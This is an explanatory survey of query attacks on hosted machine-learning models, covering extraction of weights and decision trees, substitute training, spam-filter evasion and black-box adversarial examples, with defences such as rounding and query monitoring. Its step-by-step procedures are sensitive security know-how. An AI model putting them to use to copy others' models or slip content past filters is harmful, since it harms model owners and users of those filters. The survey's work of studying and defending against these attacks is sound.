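# Query attacks on machine-learning models

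## What an attacker can learn by querying a model

A query attack on a machine-learning model relies only on the model's ordinary interface. The attacker sends inputs and uses the answers either to reconstruct part of the model or to find an input that the model gets wrong. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2005, first on spam filters and later on image classifiers. They turned to commercial translation services in 2020, and since 2023 they have also studied how to copy large language models.

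### What the user of a hosted model sees

A trained model is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application, and computes an output using its parameters, or weights. The weights are also numbers, often millions or billions of them, which training has adjusted until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. A customer's program sends an input over the internet, and the company's server runs the model and returns the output, usually for a small fee per request.

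The customer never sees the model's weights, architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) or training data. Security researchers call such a model a black box. If the attacker knows the model's internals, they call it a white box. The deployed model under attack is called the victim model.

Owners have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) mention a Google model of 340 million parameters that needed hardware costing $61,000 for each training run. They add that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training, and that collecting the data is expensive too. Today's budgets are much larger, but the reasoning still applies, because a competitor could avoid much of that expense by building a copy from the model's answers.

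*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The March 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025, defines query access as an attacker's ability to query a trained model and receive "predictions or generations". Predictions come from classifiers, while generations are the text or images that generative models produce. Customers have the same access.

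The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the harm they do. In its index, model extraction, the reconstruction of a model from its answers, is listed under privacy compromises. Black-box evasion, the search for inputs that fool a model whose internals are hidden, is listed under integrity violations. "Privacy" is an odd word for the theft of a company's weights, and Vassilev and colleagues concede that the traditional computer security term would be "confidentiality", but their field uses "privacy" for secrets about both the model and the people in its training data.

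### Kinds of answer, and what each costs the attacker

Two services can run the same model and reveal very different amounts of information about it. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as a cat, a dog or a fox. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The service can return the logits, the probabilities, both, or only the most likely class.

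| Kind of answer | What the customer receives for one photograph |
|---|---|
| Logits | cat 2.0, dog 1.0, fox 0.1 |
| Probabilities | cat 66%, dog 24%, fox 10% |
| Top few scores | cat 66%, dog 24% |
| Hard label | cat |
| Generated text | "A cat asleep on a sofa." |

Each step down the table removes some information. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, since adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. A list of top scores omits the unlikely classes, and a hard label doesn't show how close the decision was. Generated text is at the bottom, but it doesn't fit the ranking neatly. A long answer contains many word choices and so carries more information than one label, but the choices come without scores, and services commonly pick words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. Some language-model services also return the probabilities of the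 words, which puts them higher in the table.

Real services have offered most of these levels of access. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reported that Clarifai sold a detector of indecent images that returned a probability, Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for a varying number of top classes, and Google Photos attached labels without scores.

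An attacker needs more queries when the model returns less detailed answers. If the model returns a score, the attacker can see the effect of small changes to the input. For example, brightening one pixel slightly might raise the probability of "dog" from 24.0% to 24.1%. By repeating this for every pixel, the attacker can estimate the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input value changes. The gradient gives the direction in which to push the whole image. If the model returns only a hard label, such as "cat", the label stays the same through almost every small change, so most queries reveal nothing new. It flips only at the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get another.

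Ilyas and colleagues measured how the amount of output an attacker sees affects an attack on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack had to make the classifier assign a photograph to a randomly chosen wrong class while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05. With all the probabilities visible, it succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, the median rose to 49,624 and success fell to 93.6%. With the label alone, it took about 2.7 million queries and succeeded in 90% of attempts. Much of that last increase comes from having to estimate the missing score. The attack sent many randomly altered versions of each image and used how often the target label came back in place of a probability.

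The order of those three figures is more reliable than their ratio, because each setting used a different algorithm and the label-only trial covered 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the others. Methods have also improved. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, though they do not separate the easier task of causing any error from that of forcing a chosen one.

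An attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can make. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines it as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. For someone copying a whole model, the budget covers the entire project. Price is one limit on the budget. Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, and at that rate 11,550 queries would cost about $28 and 2.7 million about $6,500. Speed limits and the chance that the provider notices also limit the budget, and they probably matter more than price when an attacker sends millions of queries about a single picture.

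### Copying a model and manipulating it

Attackers query models for two main purposes: to reconstruct the model, or to make it err. (Queries can also reveal facts about the training data, for instance whether a particular person's record was in it.)

To reconstruct a model, an attacker usually collects inputs, sends them to the victim model, records its outputs and trains a new model on the pairs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models, typically to turn a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Probabilities are better training data than labels because "66% cat, 24% dog" also includes the victim's estimate of how doglike the picture is. Distilling a model from someone else's service is a method of model extraction, also known as model stealing, and the result is called an imitation model.

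A copy of a model can be graded on accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is the probability that the copy's answer is correct. Fidelity is the probability that it matches the victim model's answer, right or wrong. If a spam filter misclassifies 10 of 100 messages, a copy that gives the same 100 answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that classifies all 100 correctly has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

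Which grade of copy matters depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants a good model without paying to develop one, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. A thief wants an accurate copy and would prefer one without the victim model's mistakes, while a copy that reproduces those mistakes is more useful for reconnaissance.

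In manipulation, the attacker looks for an adversarial example, an input altered or constructed to make a model give a wrong answer. With images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The attacker can search by querying the victim model directly, as in the ImageNet experiment, but this takes thousands of queries per image.

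An attacker can also make adversarial examples using a copy of the victim model. The attacker queries the victim to train the copy, and then has white-box access to it. Gradients can be computed from the copy's weights without further queries, so the attacker sends only finished adversarial examples to the victim. An adversarial example transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies that partly explain transfer by finding that models trained separately for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries. They also note that extraction is often a step toward other attacks and rarely the end goal. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, likewise treat a successful copy as a tool for making adversarial inputs and recovering training data. The attacks on translation services in 2020 used imitation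 models to make adversarial examples.

Examples made on a substitute often fail to transfer to the real target, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, according to earlier findings cited by Ilyas and colleagues. Jagielski and colleagues argue that higher fidelity helps, but their measurements show a limit. They repeatedly trained models on the same victim's answers about small pictures of clothing, changing only the random choices made during training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures but 67.1% on pictures altered to mislead the victim. A copy can therefore match the victim closely on ordinary inputs but much less closely on the inputs an attacker cares about.

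### Finding a hidden threshold with ten questions

A simple example shows how much an attacker can learn from hard labels. Suppose a lender's model takes a single input, the applicant's credit score from 0 to 1,000, and approves the loan if the score reaches a secret threshold, say 637. The model answers only "approved" or "refused".

The attacker first asks about 500, the middle of the range from 0 to 1,000. The model returns "refused", so the threshold lies between 500 and 1,000. The attacker then asks about 750, the middle of that interval, and the model returns "approved", which leaves 500 to 750. A query at 625 returns "refused", which leaves 625 to 750. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers shrink it to 1,000 divided by 2¹⁰, or a little under one point, in this case from about 636.7 to 637.7. Ten more queries would narrow it to about a thousandth of a point.

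After ten queries, the attacker has a working copy of the model. If applicants were spread evenly over the range, the copy would disagree with the original on fewer than one in a thousand. The attacker has also learned from the same queries how to manipulate the model, because an applicant with a true score of 600 who can enter a false 638 on the form will get the loan.

An attacker would need only two queries, rather than ten, if the lender instead returned a logit that rises linearly with the credit score and crosses zero at the threshold. For example, scores of 500 and 700 might return logits of −2.74 and 1.26. The line through these points crosses zero at exactly 637, so that is the threshold.

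The halving trick relies on there being a single input and a single crossing point. If the lender instead takes a weighted sum of twenty inputs and approves applications above some total, the boundary is a flat surface in twenty dimensions. Halving along a line between an approved and a refused application finds one point on that surface, and twenty suitably placed points determine all of it, so the attacker needs only about 200 queries. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, however, has 150,528 input values, and the same procedure would take about 1.5 million queries. Even then, the attacker would not have a copy of a neural network, because its boundaries bend and fold and no single flat surface describes them.

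Estimating a gradient one pixel at a time takes more than 150,000 queries on such a photograph, and an attack needs many estimates in succession. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the pixels together in random directions and combined the resulting changes in the score to estimate the gradient. They report that this took a hundredth to a thousandth of the queries that earlier gradient-estimating attacks had needed.

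No extraction method can copy every possible model with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks output zero everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space, which an attacker must find to make a copy that agrees everywhere. For one such network, with twelve hidden units and inputs that each take 256 values, the search needs on the order of 256⁴ queries, more than four billion, even if the attacker can see the logits. These networks were constructed to be difficult, and the proof does not show that the models companies train are like them. Because such networks exist, however, an efficient extraction attack has to assume something about the model it targets. The simplest assumption is that the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, as many early spam filters were.

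## Copying simple models through their prediction services, 2005 to 2020

An attacker who sees only hard labels and can assume nothing about the model's form may do no better than guess. Angluin (1988) proved a result of this kind in *Queries and Concept Learning*, which studies a learner who tries to identify an unknown set by asking questions about it. In a membership query, the learner names one item and finds out whether it belongs to the set. The answer carries one bit of information, as does a spam filter's decision to block a message or let it through.

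Suppose the unknown set contains a single string of *n* binary digits. Angluin imagines an opponent who has not yet chosen the string and answers "no" to every membership query while at least two candidates remain. Each "no" rules out only one candidate, so the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, or 1,048,575 for a 20-digit string. Halving doesn't help, because no query splits the remaining candidates into two large groups.

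Angluin's learners do much better on some problems when they can also propose a complete rule and receive a counterexample if it is wrong. No prediction service offers that, but Angluin describes a practical substitute: comparing the proposed rule with the true one on randomly drawn items. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of items has less than a 0.99⁵⁰⁰ (about 0.7%) chance of passing 500 such comparisons. An attacker can likewise check a copied model by comparing its answers with the victim model's on a few hundred fresh inputs.

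### Getting spam past a filter

A spammer can get a message past a filter without identifying the whole filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) described an attacker who starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and an ideal message that makes the best sales pitch. Each departure from the ideal message carries a penalty. Removing the product's name, for example, would carry a larger penalty than removing most other words. Lowd and Meek asked how many membership queries the attacker needs to find the message with the lowest total penalty that the filter lets through.

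Their main results concern linear classifiers, which block a message if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. When the features can take any numerical value, the attack has four steps:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the passed message. At some point the label flips, and the feature changed last must have a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost exactly on the decision boundary. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the attacker can call this feature's weight 1. Moving the feature by one more unit then puts the message at a known distance from the boundary, on the permitted side.
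3. For every other feature, find the change that brings the message back to the boundary. If a change of 0.5 is enough, that feature's weight is 2.
4. Divide the size of each weight by the cost of changing that feature. Then disguise the ideal message by changing only the feature with the highest ratio.

The last step works because the filter's total and the attacker's cost are both simple sums, so spreading the change over several features never lowers that cost.

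Words are harder to handle because the attacker can only add or remove them, not adjust them by degrees. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a word can affect the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still found a useful algorithm for the case where every word change counts equally. It starts from the legitimate message and undoes its differences from the ideal spam, one by one, as long as the filter still passes the result. It also tries to replace any two differences with a single new one. When neither move works, the message has at most twice as many differences from the ideal spam as the best message that the filter would pass. If a passing message had fewer than half as many differences, one of them would help more than some pair of the current ones, and the algorithm would have made that swap.

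Lowd and Meek tried this algorithm on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which arrive at their weights differently. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The simulated attacker could change words from a dictionary list of 23,000 words, from the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or from 1,000 random English words.

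| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The random words gave results close to those for the common words. More than half the time, the algorithm came within 17% of the fewest word changes that could disguise the message, and its worst result needed 50% more than the fewest. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy that failed at the start because swapping words between the bodies of the two starting messages never flipped the label. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of messages would usually solve the problem.

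In practice, each query would be an email sent to a test account behind the filter. Sending ten thousand emails to disguise one advertisement would take a lot of effort, but words that help one message past the filter would probably help the next. Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse, and say an attacker who knows something about spam could use far fewer queries.

### Solving for a model's weights

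By 2016, companies were selling access to models over the internet. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML. A customer uploaded data, and the service trained a model on it, which the customer could then query. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for queries. All four services returned confidence values, typically the probability of each class, along with the label, so an answer contained much more than one bit.

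For logistic regression, one of the most widely used classifiers, these probabilities give away the whole model. A logistic model with two classes computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability *p*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* the list of weights and *b* the bias. Taking the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), known as the log-odds, undoes the conversion and gives exactly w·x + b, so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitably chosen queries are enough to find all of them.

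The table shows the outputs of a two-input model for three queries, first to four decimal places and then as an attacker would see them if the service rounded them to two.

| Input | Answer | Log-odds | Rounded answer | Log-odds from rounded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.995 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.995 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1192 | −2 | 0.12 | −1.992 |

At (0, 0) the weights have no effect, so the bias is −1. Raising the first input to 1 increases the log-odds from −1 to 1, so the first weight is 2. Raising the second input to 1 decreases the log-odds from −1 to −2, so the second weight is −1, which gives the attacker the complete model.

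With the rounded answers, the same subtraction gives a bias of about −0.99 and weights of about 1.99 and −1.00. If both inputs range evenly from 0 to 1, this copy gives a different label from the original on fewer than one input in a thousand. Rounding causes larger errors in the log-odds when the probability is close to 0 or 1. A rounded answer of 0.99 could stand for any probability from 0.985 to 0.995, so the log-odds could be anywhere from 4.18 to 5.29. An answer rounded to 1.00 gives no usable equation. The attacker can avoid most of this error by choosing inputs for which the model is less certain.

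Tramèr and colleagues trained two-class logistic models on a range of data sets and then copied every one, using an average of 41 queries and at most 113. The copies matched the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on how many input features the model has, not on the amount of training data, so copying a model built from millions of expensive records costs no more than copying one with the same number of features built from a few hundred.

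With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker needs a numerical solver, which adjusts the copy's weights until its probabilities match the recorded ones. For a five-class model with 530 unknown parameters, the copy reached 99.96% agreement with the original on test data after 265 queries and complete agreement after 530. Fewer queries than unknowns can be enough because each answer contains several probabilities.

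The same approach worked on a small neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, but less efficiently. The copy agreed with the network on 98.17% of the test data after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. A solver for a neural network can get stuck on weights that fit the recorded answers fairly well but are not the best fit. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by collecting several answers per parameter.

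By default, Amazon's service sorted each numerical input into ranges before applying the logistic model, and it did not tell customers where the ranges began and ended. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by varying one input at a time and searching for the points where the output jumped. Copying a model that predicts income from census data took 1,485 queries, including these searches, and cost 15 cents. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and told the affected companies about their results in February 2016.

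A copied model can also expose the people in its training data. Fredrikson and colleagues had earlier reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by searching for the image that the model most strongly associated with each person. This search took about 20,600 queries per face through a prediction service, or around 800,000 for all 40 people in the model. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the search on their copy. The faces looked the same as those obtained from the original model.

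### Following the branches of a decision tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether income is above 40,000, and each result leads to another test or to an endpoint called a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence value. Small changes to the input usually don't change the output, so there is no smooth formula to solve.

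Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value to identify which leaf of a decision tree an input had reached. If two inputs return "approved, 0.91374" and "approved, 0.88216", they must have reached different leaves. In their example, an item has a size of 50 and the colour red. The attacker keeps the colour fixed and tries sizes of 0 and 100, which lead to other leaves. By repeatedly halving the ranges between 50 and those two sizes, the attacker finds that the item stays in its original leaf for sizes above 40 and up to 60. The attacker then returns the size to 50 and tries each of the other colours. This gives all the conditions for one leaf and several inputs that lead to unexplored leaves. The attacker repeats the procedure until no new leaves turn up.

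BigML's service made decision trees easier to copy because it accepted incomplete queries. If the tree reached a question about a missing input, the service stopped there and returned the prediction for that point. An attacker could send an empty query to get the prediction at the top of the tree, fill in one input at a time to find which one the first question used, and work down from there. For a 318-leaf tree trained on tax data, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

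The attacks on live services produced copies that matched the originals on every tested input:

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

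Path finding works less well when several leaves share a label and a confidence value, because the attacker can mistake one leaf for another. A tree for detecting spam had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct pairs of label and confidence. When the attack used no incomplete queries, the copy agreed with this tree on 100.00% of randomly generated inputs but on only 87.20% of real test messages. The attack had probably missed leaves that cover a tiny part of the input space but receive many real emails.

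These percentages, which Tramèr and colleagues call "extraction accuracy", measure what Jagielski and colleagues later called fidelity. The spam tree shows how much the figure depends on which inputs the attacker uses to measure it.

### Copying a model from its labels alone

The obvious defense against these attacks is to stop returning confidence values, so Tramèr and colleagues repeated their work using only the predicted labels. For linear models with two classes, they could use Lowd and Meek's line searches, which took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving.

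An attacker can also train a copy using only the labels the victim model returns. In adaptive retraining, the attacker sends a batch of random inputs, trains a first copy on the answers, and looks for inputs the copy is least certain about. These lie near the copy's decision boundary, where a label from the victim model is most informative. The attacker sends them as the next batch, retrains the copy, and repeats. In experiments, this method used an average of 827 queries to produce copies of linear models that matched the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs.

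More complicated models took many more queries to copy. Logistic models with several classes took 26,000 queries on average to reach 99.9% agreement. Small neural networks took 108,200 on average to reach 99.16%, and choosing queries near the boundary was little better than choosing them at random. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a network this way would be cheaper than paying for the service.

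Those networks had only about a thousand parameters each, so the attack used roughly 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, copying a network with a million parameters would take 100 million queries. The rate may not hold for larger networks, but Tramèr and colleagues' results gave little reason to think that anyone could copy one with few queries. However, they had drawn most of their queries at random from all possible inputs, and for a network that takes photographs, nearly all possible inputs are meaningless noise.

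### Copying image classifiers with other people's photographs

In 2018 and 2019, researchers made larger networks practical to copy by choosing better queries and giving up on recovering the exact parameters. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure that earlier attacks on neural networks followed. The attacker sends a small number of realistic inputs to the victim model and trains a rough copy on its answers. The attacker then uses the copy to generate synthetic inputs, sends those to the victim model and trains again. In one version, meant to produce substitute models for fooling classifiers, the set of inputs doubles each round.

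Juuti and colleagues improved on earlier attacks by generating synthetic inputs in new ways and by tuning the training settings on the data collected so far instead of using rules of thumb. On two data sets, their copies were up to 46 percentage points more accurate than earlier copies. They also found that hard labels were enough to make an accurate copy, and that probabilities helped mainly when the attacker wanted adversarial examples that transfer to the original model. Withholding probabilities is therefore a weaker defence against copying than against adversarial examples.

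Knockoff Nets, a method published by Orekondy and colleagues in 2019, uses real photographs instead of synthetic inputs. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attacker in this method as knowing nothing about the victim model's architecture or training data, or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the victim model photographs from ImageNet, records the full list of probabilities it returns for each one, and trains a copy on the photographs and their probabilities. The copy starts from a publicly available network that already recognises everyday objects, so it only has to learn how the victim model sorts pictures.

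Most of the photographs have nothing to do with the victim's task. A victim that identifies bird species, for example, still has to spread its probabilities over those species when it receives a photograph of a lorry. Those probabilities contain information about which colours and shapes the victim associates with each species, so a copy trained on thousands of such answers can learn a good deal about birds. According to the 2021 survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network*, Orekondy and colleagues tested the method on four collections of images: general objects (Caltech256), birds (CUBS200), indoor scenes (Indoor67) and eye scans of diabetic patients (Diabetic5).

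The survey also reports a follow-up in which Atli and colleagues ran Knockoff Nets against five victim models and confirmed that it worked. It still worked when the copy and the victim had different architectures, provided that both had started from pre-trained networks. That condition is easy to meet, because developers often start with a public network to save time and data. But the condition suggests that the method works partly because of what the two models already have in common, and that a victim trained from scratch would be harder to copy.

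Researchers often grade such copies by accuracy, sometimes as a fraction of the victim's accuracy, but this is a poor measure of fidelity. Suppose a victim model classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a copy classifies 72 correctly, 0.9 times as many. The two models could give the same answer on as many as 92 pictures, if the copy repeats all 20 of the victim's mistakes and adds 8 of its own. They could agree on as few as 52, if the copy is right about every picture the victim gets wrong.

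Knockoff Nets still needs a large supply of photographs. In 2021, Truong and colleagues published a method for attackers who have no suitable data, usually called data-free model extraction or DFME. The attacker trains the copy together with a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that methods of this type create queries by maximising the difference between the victim's output and the copy's, while others look for images that the victim classifies with high confidence. In the first type, the generator keeps producing images on which the two outputs differ, and the copy keeps learning from them, even if the images don't resemble anything recognisable.

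To improve the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of the victim's output, and has to estimate it by sending slightly altered versions of each image. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of estimation in MAZE, a similar method. The estimation takes many queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that MAZE and DFME require millions, while Knockoff Nets requires thousands. Almost anyone can download a public collection of photographs, so attackers have little reason to choose a data-free attack on an ordinary image classifier. Data-free attacks are more useful against models whose inputs are rare or private.

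### Rounding the answers and watching the queries

Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding the reported probabilities as a defence on the models they had copied. For logistic models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone.

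Rounding gave most decision trees more protection. The attack on a tree uses the confidence value to tell leaves apart, and rounding gives more leaves the same value. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but two trees required rounding to two places. Trees that predict a number, such as a price, gained no protection, because the predicted number itself identified the leaf. A provider therefore can't choose a safe level of rounding without considering the type of model. Some customers also need precise probabilities for their own calculations.

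Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single training record can influence a model, does not prevent this kind of copying either. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, a training method ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about anyone's records, but an attacker can still recover all its weights by solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a provider would have to apply the technique to the model's parameters instead, but leave open how to do so.

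A provider can also look for suspicious customers without changing its answers. Juuti and colleagues proposed PRADA, a detector that examines each client's successive queries and raises an alarm when their distribution departs from the bell-shaped normal distribution that the team associates with ordinary use. Attackers who generate synthetic inputs tend to produce a different pattern because they choose each new query to explore the model's boundaries. The researchers report that PRADA detected all the earlier extraction attacks and raised no false alarms.

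All those attacks used synthetic queries, so the perfect detection rate does not show whether the method would catch an attack that uses natural inputs. Juuti and colleagues wrote that extraction research had so far assumed an attacker without a large set of natural inputs. Knockoff Nets dropped that assumption a year later by sending ordinary photographs as queries.

The absence of false alarms is also less reassuring than it sounds, because honest customers send odd queries too. A developer might test an application with computer-generated pictures, a security camera might send thousands of nearly identical frames, and a hospital might switch to a new scanner. Suppose a service has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are attackers, and a detector catches all ten but also flags 1% of the honest customers. About 1,000 of its roughly 1,010 alarms would be false. The provider could not simply block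 everyone it flagged, and investigating each case would take time.

### How the early attacks stand now

Equation solving still works against the models for which Tramèr and colleagues designed it. Zhao and colleagues say it needs one to four queries per parameter for linear models and still threatens logistic regression and similar classifiers, which companies still use widely. They add that the equations become increasingly hard to write down and solve for deep networks. Later researchers have recovered the exact weights of some networks by other mathematical methods.

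Attackers have also used equation solving to recover settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly training penalises large weights. At the end of training, the effects of the data and the penalty on the weights cancel exactly, which gives an equation for the penalty's strength. Zhao and colleagues credit the idea to Wang and Gong, and note that it requires the model's architecture and parameters, which an attacker might first have to extract. They also cite an attack by Yan and colleagues that repeatedly sends the same queries to models protected by differential privacy and analyses the varying answers.

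For larger models, Zhao and colleagues find that the attacker's data largely determines the result. Attackers with inputs similar to the victim's training data typically get the most faithful copies. Unrelated data also works, but often requires more queries or extra techniques to compensate. Data-free attacks usually need the most computing power and may produce less faithful copies.

Researchers still use the methods of this period to test new ideas. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets and one other extraction attack throughout its experiments. The second attack trains a copy on the probabilities that the victim model returns for a separate set of inputs, a setting the paper traces to Tramèr and colleagues and to Jagielski and colleagues.

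## Searching for inputs that fool a classifier, 2016 to 2023

An attacker who only wants to fool a classifier can use a much less accurate copy, called a substitute, than someone trying to steal the model would accept. The substitute can be wrong about many ordinary inputs as long as the attacker can use it to find changes that push the victim model toward a mistake. Once trained, it can produce any number of adversarial examples without further queries, though some will fail on the victim. Searching directly on the victim usually succeeds more often but requires a new set of queries for every image.

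### Training a substitute from a hundred digits

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked models that they could reach only through online services. Their attacker sees hard labels and knows roughly what the model does, but has neither its training data nor its architecture. Against a model that reads handwritten digits, the attack has four steps:

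1. Collect about ten pictures of each digit and have the victim model label them.
2. Choose a network design that suits pictures and train it on the labelled set.
3. For each picture, use the substitute's weights to compute how its score for the victim's label would change if each pixel became brighter. Make a new picture by brightening the pixels that would raise the score and darkening those that would lower it, all by the same small step.
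4. Have the victim label the new pictures, add them to the set and train the substitute again. Then return to step 3.

Each round doubles the set of pictures, so 100 become 6,400 after six rounds. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the step was usually 0.1, so a pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.5 or 0.3. Papernot and colleagues chose these directions because the substitute's output changes quickly along them, and the attacker needs more labels there to trace the victim's decision boundaries. They also tried random noise as queries, but the substitutes failed to learn from it.

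The attacker then makes adversarial examples on the substitute. Papernot and colleagues mostly used the fast gradient sign method, an earlier white-box attack by Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here *x* is the original picture, *L* is the substitute's error on it, and ∇L is the gradient of that error. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient value and shifts every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error.

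The team first tried this on MetaMind, a service that trained networks automatically on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and 36 hours later could query a model that was 94.97% accurate. They built one substitute starting from 150 other MNIST pictures and a second starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the substitutes classified only 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly. With ε at 0.3, the MetaMind model still misclassified 84.24% of the examples made using the first substitute and 78.72% of those made using the second.

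Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on digit classifiers they had trained with Amazon's and Google's services. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered digits that each service misclassified, again with ε at 0.3.

| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
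|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The last row comes from a version of the attack that uses fewer queries. The set doubles three times, from 100 to 800, and each of the next three rounds adds 400 new pictures, for 2,000 queries in all. This version also reverses the direction of the step every few rounds. It did almost as well as the full attack in two columns, worse in a third and better in the fourth. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a form of logistic regression, which probably explains why the simpler substitute did so well against it after only 800 queries.

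The high success rates depend on large changes to the images. An ε of 0.3 leaves a digit legible, but it is six times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues later set for photographs. When Papernot and colleagues tested a model they had trained themselves, 22.35% of examples transferred with ε at 0.25 and 85.22% with ε at 0.5. The attack was also untargeted, so any wrong digit counted as a success. As ε grew, the MetaMind model labelled most pictures as 4 or 8.

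### Why examples transfer, and when they don't

If two models have gradients with the same signs for a given picture, the fast gradient sign method makes the same change for both. Papernot and colleagues therefore checked whether their substitutes' gradient signs matched the victim's across 10,000 digits. They used a chi-squared test, which measures how far the matches depart from chance. The scores ranged from 61,403 to 88,813, while two random sets of signs scored 596. The signs agreed most often in the centre of the picture, where the digit is.

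The test supports the idea that related gradients cause transfer, but its score does not predict which substitute will work best. The substitute with the lowest score, 61,403, had the same architecture as the victim and the highest transfer rate in the comparison, 75.74%. Papernot and colleagues conclude that the choice of architecture matters little, although the other substitutes' transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. The one with the lowest rate had no convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images.

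A substitute's accuracy does not reliably predict how well its examples transfer to the victim. Against a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced examples that transferred as well as or better than those from two substitutes with 71.42%. The substitute can also be a different kind of model from the victim. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports substitutes that matched more than 80% of the labels from several kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models, which classify an input by comparing it with stored examples.

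Targeted examples are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai's image classifier with examples made on several public ImageNet networks at once. Building the examples required no queries, but according to Ilyas and colleagues, only 18% of the targeted ones worked.

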